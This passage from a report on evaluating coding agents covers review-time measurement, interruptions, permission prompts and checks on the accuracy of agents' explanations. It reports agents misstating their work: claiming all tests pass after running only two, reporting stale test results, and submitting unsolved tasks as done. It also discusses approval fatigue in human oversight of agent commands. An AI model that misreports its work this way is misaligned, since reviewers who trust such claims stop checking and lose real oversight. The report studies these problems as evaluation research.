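Logs also raise more serious privacy concerns than timestamps on a code host, because a browser extension can record every page a person visits. An evaluator can reduce these concerns by logging only activity in the code host and the editor, and by keeping a total for each change and deleting the underlying events. The evaluator should first compute totals for several thresholds, since trying another one later would require the deleted events.

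### Screen recordings and eye tracking

A screen recording shows more of what happened in the gaps. A labeller watches the video and marks when each activity starts and stops, and the evaluator adds up the time spent on activities that count as review. For the METR trial, Becker and colleagues had people label 128 recordings, totalling 143 hours, to a resolution of about ten seconds. The scheme had 27 categories, including writing a prompt, waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up code that the developer had accepted. Labellers had to be programmers. The researchers checked one submission in ten and paid a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

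Even so, labelling involves judgement calls that affect the measured review time. Under METR's instructions, a stretch in which somebody mostly writes code counts as writing, and reading gets its own label only if it lasts around half a minute, so many quick looks at existing code will be counted as writing. When the screen is still, the labeller has to guess whether the person appears to be thinking or appears to have left the computer, because each has its own label. The idle-gap problem therefore remains even in the most careful of the common methods, though a human guess informed by the surrounding minutes is probably better than a fixed threshold.

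The activity analysis used only 84 hours of video, from 74 of the 128 recordings. The researchers dropped recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed from the developer's own report by more than 20%. A study of review time should publish the number in that last group, because those disagreements are the errors that the recordings could reveal. The labellers also started with shorter recordings, and many developers didn't bother to record small edits after a review, so the videos cover rework least.

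Screen recordings can capture messages from colleagues who did not agree to be recorded. METR's activity labels include messaging teammates and doing something unrelated, such as watching a video. METR told participants that it would not share the videos outside the organisation. A review study could go further by having participants record a single window that contains only the change.

Eye tracking is the most expensive option. A camera near the screen estimates where the reviewer is looking, software groups the estimates into fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), and the evaluator adds up the fixations on the changed lines. This distinguishes reading from leaving a page open. It can also show that nobody looked at a particular function, which would have been useful to know in the case of Tom and the address code. The estimates drift as people shift in their chairs, and with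 small text an error of a line or two assigns the reading to the wrong code. Reviewers can also look at a line without understanding it. Most reviewers would be reluctant to let an employer record their gaze continuously, so the method suits laboratory sessions with volunteers better than daily work.

An evaluator can collect self-reports for every review, record a random sample of reviews, and use the recordings to correct the self-reports. Suppose reviewers report an average of 18 minutes over 400 reviews. In 40 recorded reviews, they report an average of 20 minutes, but the recordings show 25. The correction factor is 25 / 20 = 1.25, so the corrected average for all 400 is 22.5 minutes. The factor has to be estimated separately for each agent, because a shared factor will bias the comparison if reviewers underestimate their time more on one agent's code than on another's.

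### METR's 2025 trial

The METR trial still shows most clearly why these instruments matter, although its AI tools are long out of date. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing, about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

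Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided whether AI was allowed on each task, using a simulated coin flip for nearly all of them. This order prevented anyone from saving the easy tasks for one condition. Fixing the tasks in advance also meant that producing more lines of code or more pull requests with AI could not improve its measured result.

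To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(*T*) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(*F*) + error

Here *T* is the time that the developer reported, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The percentage change in time is *e*^*β* − 1. The equation includes the forecast because some tasks are longer than others. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI allowed. After adjusting for the forecast, AI increased the time by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

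Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent about 119. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, who saw the study's design but not its results, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

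Developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time either kind took. A reviewer who says that one agent's changes are quicker to check than another's is also judging how a tool affects time, so an evaluator shouldn't take the claim on trust.

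The recordings are more informative about reviewing than the headline result is. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reading and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. The valid recordings averaged 68 minutes, so 9% is roughly six minutes a task, if recordings with and without AI were about equally long. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they received in Cursor, so they spent some of that reading time on suggestions they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour on an AI attempt that he then threw away. An evaluator who starts timing when a pull request opens will miss all of this time.

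The trial timed the developers who produced the changes, but not the other developers who reviewed the pull requests on most of these projects. A reviewer could therefore have spent an extra hour on every AI-assisted change without affecting the 19% figure. The closest measure of review is the time developers spent editing their changes after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

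The method carries over to reviewers if the AI variable becomes the agent that wrote the change and *T* becomes active review time. The forecast should come from somebody who has seen only the bug report. The size of the change should not replace the forecast as the measure of difficulty, because the agent partly determines that size. Adjusting for it would hide the extra review time an agent causes by rewriting nine files when three lines would do.

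### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second study in August 2025, and it went less well than the original trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, AI now appeared to cut completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

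By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

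An experiment can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% for five of them and by 80% for the other five, it saves 45% overall. If he submits only the first five because he wouldn't mind doing them by hand, the experiment measures a saving of 10%, however carefully it assigns tasks to be done with or without AI.

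An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much of the speed-up from AI might have been missed because of which tasks and people were left out of the data. Using assumptions chosen to favour large benefits, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. The 20% figure is a guess at what the missing tasks and people would have shown. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence for how much more.

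Self-report also began to fail for a mechanical reason. Developers who ran agents would start an unrelated task while the agent worked, and some told METR that they found it hard to say how long either had taken. Somebody who supervises three agents between 10:00 and 11:00 can honestly report an hour for each, which makes three hours of work in one. A simple accounting rule prevents this: each minute belongs to the one change that the person is attending to, and the minutes for all changes may not exceed the hours worked. A log of the active window can enforce the rule where memory cannot. (Time lost in switching between tasks is a further cost, and it needs its own measurement.)

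METR is considering redesigns that include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would reduce withheld tasks but increase refusals, and it would have less power to detect an effect. METR also plans to use more records of ordinary work, but these have selection problems too. In a note on estimating time savings from agents' transcripts, METR (2026) warns that people use AI where they expect it to help, and sometimes for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so a tenfold time saving on logged tasks does not mean ten times the value.

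Comparing review time between two coding agents avoids the worst of this problem. All of the code is AI-written, so no participant has to work without AI. The researchers can choose the changes and assign them to reviewers at random, so participants can't withhold any. Reviewers can still abandon a change halfway, as some METR participants did with their AI-free tasks. The changes they abandon are likely to take the longest to read, so the study should count the minutes spent on them.

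### Predicting review effort from the submitted change

Timing reviewers is laborious, so researchers have looked for proxies in repository data. If the size and structure of a change predicted the effort of reviewing it, a project could estimate that effort without timing anyone and assign the most demanding changes to reviewers who have time for them.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, built such a model from 33,707 agent-written pull requests. It uses only what is known at submission, such as the number of added lines, the types of file and the length of the description. It predicts whether a change will fall in the top 20% for effort, which the paper defines as the number of reviews and comments. The paper reports accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high-effort change above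 a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The model reached an AUC of 0.96 when it was trained on older changes and tested on newer ones. By flagging a fifth of the queue, it caught 69% of the high-effort changes. Size alone did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.93. On repositories that were not in the training data, the full model fell to 0.83 and size alone to 0.65. Each project presumably has its own habits in how much it discusses large changes, and a model trained on that project can use them. A team that adopts the model for a new project is likely to see an AUC closer to 0.83.

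A model can also have a high AUC but little practical use. Among the 1,699 changes under 51 lines, the model had an AUC of 0.96. But when it flagged a fifth of them, only 3.5% of the flagged changes were high-effort, compared with 0.9% when it used size alone. That is about 12 high-effort changes instead of 3 among about 340 flagged. The gain was larger for changes of 124 to 324 lines, where about half of the flagged changes were high-effort, compared with a third when it used size alone.

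The bigger difficulty is that the model predicts the volume of comments and reviews. Dao and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that this volume directly reflects how much attention a change takes from maintainers. Tom wrote two comments in 22 minutes, but another reviewer might have spent an hour on the same change and written nothing. In the paper's own data, 28.3% of the changes were merged within a minute of submission, which scores as very low effort. Either nobody read such a change, or a developer read it in the agent's own interface before the pull request existed, and the repository has no record of that effort. The rate of near-instant merges was 42.9% for Codex and 0.1% for Copilot. A difference in how people use the two tools seems a likelier explanation than Codex's code being so much easier to check.

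In July, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried a harder version of the task in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They predicted the actual number of comments and hours to merge for human-written and agent-written changes from AIDev, the public collection that Dao and colleagues had used. Their models used the size of the change, the length of its title and description, the popularity of the project, and the hour and weekday of submission.

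| What the model predicts | R-squared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of review comments | 0.20 | 1.00 comment |
| Time to merge (merged changes only) | 0.12 | 24 hours |

An R-squared of 0.12 means the model accounts for 12% of the variation in wait times, so predicting the wait from everything in the submission is only a little better than guessing the average every time. The average error of 24 hours is about 65 times as long as Tom's active review.

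The low R-squared is roughly what one should expect for latency. A model can learn that changes submitted on a Friday wait over the weekend, but it has no information about delays that arise because the only person who understands the invoicing code is on holiday, the automated tests are stuck behind another team's, or nobody may merge before Wednesday's release. Pansuriya and colleagues point to causes of this kind and conclude that such predictions can help a project sort its queue but should not be used to decide anything automatically. Active review time may still be predictable, since reading time could depend quite strongly on the size of a change even if the wait depends almost entirely on the calendar.

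The two papers' results differ less than 0.96 and 0.12 suggest, because picking out the most discussed fifth of changes is easier than predicting an exact number. Neither comments nor hours to merge measure the minutes reviewers spend. We still need a validation study that times a few hundred reviews, using logs and a sample of recordings, to test whether size, comments or anything else in the repository tracks active review time. Until somebody runs one, a model like that of Dao and colleagues is best understood as a forecast of how much people will write.

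### When comments fall because nobody is reading

A team that sees fewer comments on its agent's changes will be inclined to credit the agent. The average number of comments per change is a product of two things:

comments per change = share of changes that reviewers read × comments on each change they read

Suppose that in spring the reviewers read 80% of an agent's changes properly and leave three comments on each of those, for an average of 2.4 comments per change. By autumn the queue is longer, the agent has a decent reputation, and they read only 40%. The code has got worse, so they leave four comments on each change they read, but the average falls to 1.6. A dashboard tracking comments per change would show this one-third drop as an improvement.

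Reviewers can also respond to a problem without leaving a review comment. A reviewer may fix the problem by hand because that is quicker than explaining it, so the response becomes rework instead of a comment. Or the reviewer may type the complaint into the agent's chat window, where the repository does not record it.

Active review time partly shows whether a fall in comments reflects better code or less careful reviewing. If comments fall while minutes per change hold steady, people are still reading and the code may have improved. If both fall, the code may be cleaner or the reviewers may have given up, and review time can't show which. The evaluator therefore also needs to place known faults in the review queue and measure how many the reviewers find. If they find 70% of these seeded faults in spring at 22 minutes per change, and 70% in autumn at 12 minutes, the team has saved ten minutes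 on each review. If they find only 30% in autumn, reviews are shorter because the reviewers are no longer reading the code as carefully.

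## Measuring how often an agent interrupts engineers, and at what cost

Review time does not include the effect of an agent's interruptions on people's other work. When the billing agent asked Ana whether an invoice with no postcode should show a blank or a dash, she may have needed only a moment to answer. She then had to find her place again in her own code, and no review log records that time.

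### Four kinds of interruption

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of programming assistants that act unprompted, treats an interruption as an event that breaks up and blocks an ongoing task but lets the person resume it afterwards. Coding agents cause at least four kinds of interruption.

| Kind | Example | Needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Blank or dash for a missing postcode? | The agent could not find the answer itself, and a wrong guess would matter |
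| Permission request | Approve the installation of a package? | A careful person might refuse |
| Unsolicited suggestion | This loop could be shorter | The engineer adopts it and the project keeps it |
| Notice that work awaits review | The postcode fix is ready | Somebody has to make a decision now |

An evaluator should count permission requests, questions and notices separately because they have different remedies and some are more urgent than others. A team can remove most permission requests by changing a setting, but it can't use a setting to answer a question such as what the accounts department wants on an invoice. A notice can usually wait until the engineer reaches a stopping point, whereas a question may leave the agent idle until the engineer answers.

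Engineers also interrupt themselves to check on an agent, and the log should record these checks separately from interruptions by the agent. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones.

### Resumption lag

Resumption lag is the time a person needs to get back into a task after returning to it. Laboratory researchers usually measure it from the instruction to resume until the first physical response, such as a mouse click, and find that it lasts a few seconds. In programming, the first click comes too early to mark the end of the lag, because somebody can click through files for minutes before remembering what to do next. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber therefore measured edit lag, the time between returning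 to a programming task and making the first edit.

Researchers analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session whenever the editor had been inactive for 15 minutes. In sessions that contained any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. They were quicker when they returned to the last method (a named block of code) they had edited. In the data set that recorded this, they started editing within a minute in 35% of such sessions. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, which reports on 86 programmers' sessions and a survey of 414, gives the usual delay as 10 to 15 minutes.

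Parnin and Rugaber's data don't justify counting 10 or 15 minutes of lost time for every question from an agent. They did not know why the programmers had stopped, so the breaks they studied include lunches and meetings. A programmer who debugs for half an hour before the first edit is working as well as recovering from the break. The 15-minute rule also excludes the short breaks that an agent's question is most likely to cause.

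Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, shadowed 24 developers, analysts and managers for about three days each. When people resumed interrupted work on the same day, they did so after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. That figure is the time they spent away from the task, during which they worked on more than two other things on average. Treating it as resumption lag would wrongly attribute more than four hours of lost time to an agent that asked ten questions.

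Measuring time alone may also miss some effects of interruptions. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly students, answered emails as a human resources manager while a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes in some conditions. Not counting the interruptions, they finished in 20.3 to 20.6 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote somewhat shorter emails and rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. Programmers have more to keep in mind than people answering routine emails, so they may well not speed up in the same way. Evaluators should still add a short rating of stress or effort to the log.

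To measure the lag after an agent's request, the evaluator can record when the engineer closes the request and when they next edit the earlier task. Engineers also pause between edits when nothing interrupts them, so the evaluator should measure the time to the next edit from comparable uninterrupted moments too. If the average is six minutes after a request and two minutes otherwise, the request accounts for about four minutes of the delay.

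Edit lag works less well for engineers who now write little code by hand. For them, the log needs to record another sign that work has resumed, such as a new instruction to an agent or a comment on a change. Recovery time probably also depends on the task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security work. None of the studies described here measured resumption lag after a coding agent's question, so an evaluator has to measure it.

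### Logging each request

For each request, the log should record its type, when it arrived, what the engineer was doing at the time, when they opened and closed it, when they resumed the earlier work, and what the agent did with the answer. These measurements use the same instruments as timing reviews.

The evaluator also needs a rule for what counts as a request. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, counts a clarification request only if the agent outwardly asks for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission that the task needs. It doesn't count doubts in the agent's private reasoning or optional follow-ups unrelated to the task. This rule is good for judging whether an agent asks when it should, but a log for measuring the burden on engineers should include the optional follow-ups, since they take attention too.

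Suppose Ana's agent finishes two tasks in a morning and makes five requests.

| Request | Response time | Ana's attention | Resumption lag | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package? | 1 min | 0.5 min | 1.5 min | No |
| Blank or dash? | 6 min | 2 min | 8 min | Yes |
| Which folder for tests? | 3 min | 1 min | 5 min | No |
| Shorten a loop? | 2 min | 0.5 min | 3.5 min | No |
| Fix ready for review | 45 min | 1 min | 2 min | Yes |

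The agent caused 2.5 interruptions per finished task. In total, Ana spent 5 minutes attending to the five interruptions and 20 minutes getting back to work, so each interruption took an average of 5 minutes of her time. Two of the five, or 40%, were needed. Response time measures how long the request waited, which may have delayed the agent but took none of Ana's time. Her minutes after she opens the change count as active review time, so the evaluator leaves them out of interruption time to avoid counting them twice.

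The number of interruptions should include those from tasks the agent failed to finish. Otherwise an agent that asks twenty questions and gives up would seem to interrupt engineers rarely. Short interruptions also accumulate. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that level of use, three five-minute interruptions an hour would add up to five hours a week.

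To find out whether an engineer's answer changed the agent's work, the evaluator can restart the agent from just before the question and tell it to use its own judgement. If the resulting code behaves the same, the answer made no difference. Agents vary from run to run, so this takes several runs with the answer and several without. A question can still be sensible when the answer only confirms what the agent would have done, so a maintainer who sees the situation but not the answer should judge whether a competent colleague would have asked.

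### Precision and recall of questions

An agent that never asks questions has the lowest possible interruption count, but it may build the wrong thing. Answering the question about the dash took Ana ten minutes, including the lag. If the agent would have guessed wrong half the time, and a wrong guess would have taken an hour to repair, asking saved an expected 20 minutes.

Evaluators can use precision and recall to separate useful questions from excessive ones. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were needed, and recall is the share of needed questions that the agent asked. For example, if evaluators prepare ten tasks and remove eight facts that only a person could supply, there are eight needed questions.

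| Agent | Questions asked | Needed questions asked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 30% | 75% |
| B | 5 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |

Agent A interrupts people unnecessarily 14 times, agent B has to guess four of the missing facts, and agent C has to guess all eight. Choosing between A and B requires estimating how much harm an interruption does and how much a wrong guess does.

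Recent benchmarks measure parts of this. *CONTRA* (2026) evaluates methods for asking questions on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 fully specified ones, with at most five questions per task. It counts a question as correct if it matches one on the benchmark's list that the agent has not already asked about, and GPT-4o decides on matches by a majority of three judgements. Questions on the fully specified tasks count against precision. For example, if 40 of an agent's 50 questions on underspecified tasks are correct, its precision on those tasks is 80%, but another 30 questions on fully specified tasks would lower its overall precision to 40 out of 80, or 50%. The method depends on the list, so a sensible question that the list's writers overlooked is counted as incorrect.

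*AM-Bench* records only whether a run contains at least one request, so it does not distinguish one question from ten. To estimate how the run would have ended, it replaces the result with the average of three runs in which the same agent had the full instructions:

estimated result = (1 − *C*) × actual result + *C* × average result with full instructions

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with full instructions therefore gets 80% credit for any run where it asked something relevant. That is generous, because the agent may have asked about something other than the missing fact, or the user may not have known the answer.

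Other benchmarks also combine the two concerns. *ClarEval* (2026) measures how many missing requirements an agent identifies before coding and penalises redundant questions. Most of the eleven agents it tested lacked systematic clarification skills. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which penalises both excessive questions and failures to ask for help. It also describes LHAW, where models differed widely in when and how they asked questions across 285 underspecified tasks. Timing matters because a question saves less work once the agent has built three files on a guess. *CONTRA* has a separate score that rewards asking needed questions earlier.

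An agent can ask fewer questions without writing worse code. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about things that affect success and that the user is likely to know. The model matched GPT-5's performance on the paper's underspecified software tasks, at 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. What the user knows matters because a question about a database setting that Ana has never heard of interrupts her and still leaves the agent guessing.

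A simulated user answered the agent's questions in that study. Simulated users have no other work to return to, so a benchmark that relies on them can count questions but cannot measure resumption lag. In daily work, engineers have real lags, but nobody has a list of the questions the agent needed to ask. A team can estimate missed questions from rework. If an engineer has to repair a change because the agent assumed something that a person could have told it, the evaluator records one missed question.

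### Suggestions that nobody requested

Early code assistants interrupted people almost continuously. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code whenever the programmer paused. They gave 21 programmers short tasks, then had each watch a recording of the session and label what they had been doing. The programmers saw 1,024 suggestions, about four a minute, and accepted 34% of them. They spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. In total, they spent 51.5% of their time dealing with Copilot, which also included waiting for suggestions, editing them and writing prompts.

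Nobody worked without Copilot for comparison, and the accepted code replaced code that people would otherwise have written, so these percentages do not show that Copilot wasted half the session. The labels also show that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later. They went on to edit 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first. Acceptance rates do not measure this later checking and editing, and an evaluator who stopped timing at acceptance would also leave it out.

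Newer assistants can wait for a better moment to interrupt. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant in an editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days in their ordinary jobs. The assistant suggested code quality improvements at three points in their work, and the researchers logged whether developers opened, dismissed or ignored each of the 229 suggestions.

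| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved to the project history) a set of edits | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers were most receptive to the assistant's offers after finishing a piece of work. One participant compared the offers that followed a declined edit to advertising. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, and the assistant offered different things at different times. It offered to review finished code, but after a declined edit it tried the edit again. Some of the difference in receptiveness could come from what the assistant offered. That a developer opened an offer is also weak evidence that it helped, since only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

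Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code when the assistant started the conversation and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand, but the developers may just as well have brought harder problems to the assistant than it found unprompted. The timer stopped when they accepted or copied the code, so it did not measure how long they took to return to their earlier work.

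Preference studies also don't measure how much suggestions disrupt work. In a 65-person study cited in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, 90% preferred an assistant that adapted to the user's state, against 47% for one that was persistently active. To measure disruption, a study needs a control group whose assistant responds only to requests, like the prompt-only version in *Assistance or Disruption?*, and must time how long participants in both groups take to return to work.

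### Permission requests and habitual approval

Permission requests can stop an agent from doing damage only if people read them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

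Users who approve 97% of commands could still be perfectly vigilant, if the 3% they refuse are exactly the dangerous ones. To distinguish vigilance from habit, researchers need to plant dangerous commands among the safe ones. According to the website Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's figures, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, if the later commands were no harder to recognise.

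Given those figures, frequent prompts seem to take too much time for the few dangerous commands they catch. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, each taking half a minute, and ten of the commands are dangerous. At a 13.6% detection rate, engineers spend more than eight hours on the prompts and stop one or two of the ten. But Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read a proposal when it describes the whole approach. Asking engineers to approve one plan may therefore be more useful than asking them to approve dozens of single commands.

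In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Judging it fully also requires knowing how many safe commands it blocked. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but those customers chose the mode themselves, and more pull requests could mean more review.

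Permission settings also affect any comparison between agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share is more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Growing trust may explain part of the rise, but The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may be adjusting the default to suit their preferences. An agent may appear to interrupt experienced users less only because they have switched the prompts off, so an evaluator should hold the setting constant or report results for each setting.

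Users also interrupt agents, at a rate of 5% after about ten sessions and around 9% once they are experienced, according to the wiki summary. Experienced users may be intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. This ratio is second-hand, could vary a lot with task difficulty, and doesn't show how many of the agent's questions were needed. An evaluator could learn more by reading a sample of the users' interruptions, because each one that corrects a wrong assumption is probably another question the agent should have asked.

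### Supervising several agents at once

Coding agents are meant to free engineers for other work, including supervising more agents. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a user's time an agent frees. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with the agent OpenHands, in random order. The researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed to solve alone. The students solved 25% of tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent.

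Among correct solutions, user effort averaged 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Chen and colleagues counted the whole Copilot session as effort, but for the agent they counted only the gaps between its last action before each user message and its first action afterwards. These gaps include reading, thinking and typing, but also any time when the user was looking elsewhere. Including the agent's working time raises its average to 27.9 minutes. The comparison excludes failed attempts, so the Copilot average may come from only about five people.

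The agent was therefore working alone for about 15 of the 28 minutes. Participants had nothing else to do, and one complained of just sitting there. If an engineer could fill every wait with work on another agent's task, each task would take 12.5 minutes of the engineer's time, and output would be more than double that of running one agent at a time. But if each task requires four returns to the agent, and the engineer needs three minutes to reorient each time, the human time per task rises to 24.5 minutes and most of the gain disappears.

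The three-minute figure is invented, and Chen and colleagues' data cannot replace it because participants did only one task at a time. None of the other studies described here timed engineers supervising several agents either. Developers who worked in parallel in METR's follow-up trial had trouble saying how long each task took. Usage data from single sessions cannot measure the lag, because it occurs between sessions.

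To measure interruptions directly, researchers could randomly assign engineers to supervise one, two or four agents on prepared tasks. They would log which task the engineer left for each request and how long the engineer took to resume it, even if that task was another agent's work. They could also deliver some requests immediately and hold others until the engineer finished the current step. Holding requests should help engineers resume their tasks sooner but leave agents idle for longer, and the experiment would show at what number of agents the extra waiting outweighs the time saved. The experiment should include some dangerous commands and faulty changes, since an engineer with four agents could keep up by approving everything.

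## Testing whether an agent's explanations help reviewers

Tom read the agent's description of the billing change before he read the code, and it led him to skim the part that contained the fault. Engineers who supervise several agents have less time for each change and will probably depend on these descriptions more. Evaluators therefore need to test an agent's explanations as well as its code.

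A coding agent explains its work in several places. In the pull request description, it says what the change does and sometimes gives reasons, such as why the program crashed or why it chose one fix over another. It also writes comments in the code, which remain after the merge and can mislead people who never see the pull request. Finally, it reports on its own checks, usually by stating that the tests pass.

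Each of these texts should be accurate, complete and useful. It is accurate if it matches the code and the log of commands the agent ran, and complete if it mentions everything risky or unfinished. It is useful if reviewers decide better or faster with it than without it. These properties need separate tests, because an explanation can have some and lack others. "Edits the invoice code" is accurate but gives a reviewer almost no information. A list of two hundred edits could be accurate and complete but take longer to read than the code.

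### Checking accuracy claim by claim

To measure accuracy, a rater splits the explanation into claims that can each be true or false on their own. For example, "Fixes the crash and adds a test" contains two claims. The rater leaves out offers to make further changes because they contain no claims. The rater then compares each claim with the submitted code and the command log, and marks it supported, contradicted or undetermined.

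Suppose an agent adds payment reminders to the billing program, and its description makes five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get a reminder 14 days after the due date | The code adds 14 days to the due date | Supported |
| Customers who have paid get no reminder | The code skips paid invoices, and a trial run confirms it | Supported |
| The change includes a test for each of these rules | The test file contains both | Supported |
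| All tests pass | The agent ran only the two new tests; a full run gives 209 passes and 3 failures | Contradicted |
| The email provider accepts at most 100 messages a minute | Neither the repository nor the log mentions a limit | Undetermined |

The evidence supports three of the five claims, or 60%. If the rater leaves out the undetermined claim, the share rises to 75%. The evaluator should publish all three counts, because the second method doesn't lower an agent's score for making claims that nobody can check.

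The untrue claim is probably the most harmful one, but neither percentage reflects this. A reviewer who believes that all tests pass has little reason to run them. Claims about tests should therefore have their own figure. The rater should check the log to see whether the agent ran the tests, and rerun them on the submitted code, because an agent may edit the code after testing it and still report the old result. Jarmak similarly treats an agent's report that it has finished a task as a sign only that the work is ready to check, and requires independent evidence that it is complete. She cites a set of 1,750 runs in which one of four models submitted work in all its trials but solved the task in only 44% of them.

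Two raters should judge the claims independently before they discuss them. If most claims are true, the raters will agree often even if they are careless, so the evaluator should also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. By chance, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. A low kappa often means the rules for splitting or judging claims need work.

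### Error rates in one AI-written program

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) used a similar procedure to check what Claude told its user while building Extractor, a real program that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. No person wrote any of its 21,000 lines of code. A language model split Claude's 678 replies into 9,967 parts, and Leith kept the 6,818 that a reader would notice most, such as concluding paragraphs, bold text and summary tables. Two models from competing companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged about 3,900 of these against the code, the session transcripts and the project's history. The table gives Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were within two percentage points.

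| Kind of statement | Number judged | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the number of passing tests | 2,461 | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | 418 | 91.1% |
| What caused a problem | 308 | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 712 | 79.4% |

The last figure understates accuracy because every proposal the user declined counts as inaccurate. Excluding those proposals raises it to 93.4%.

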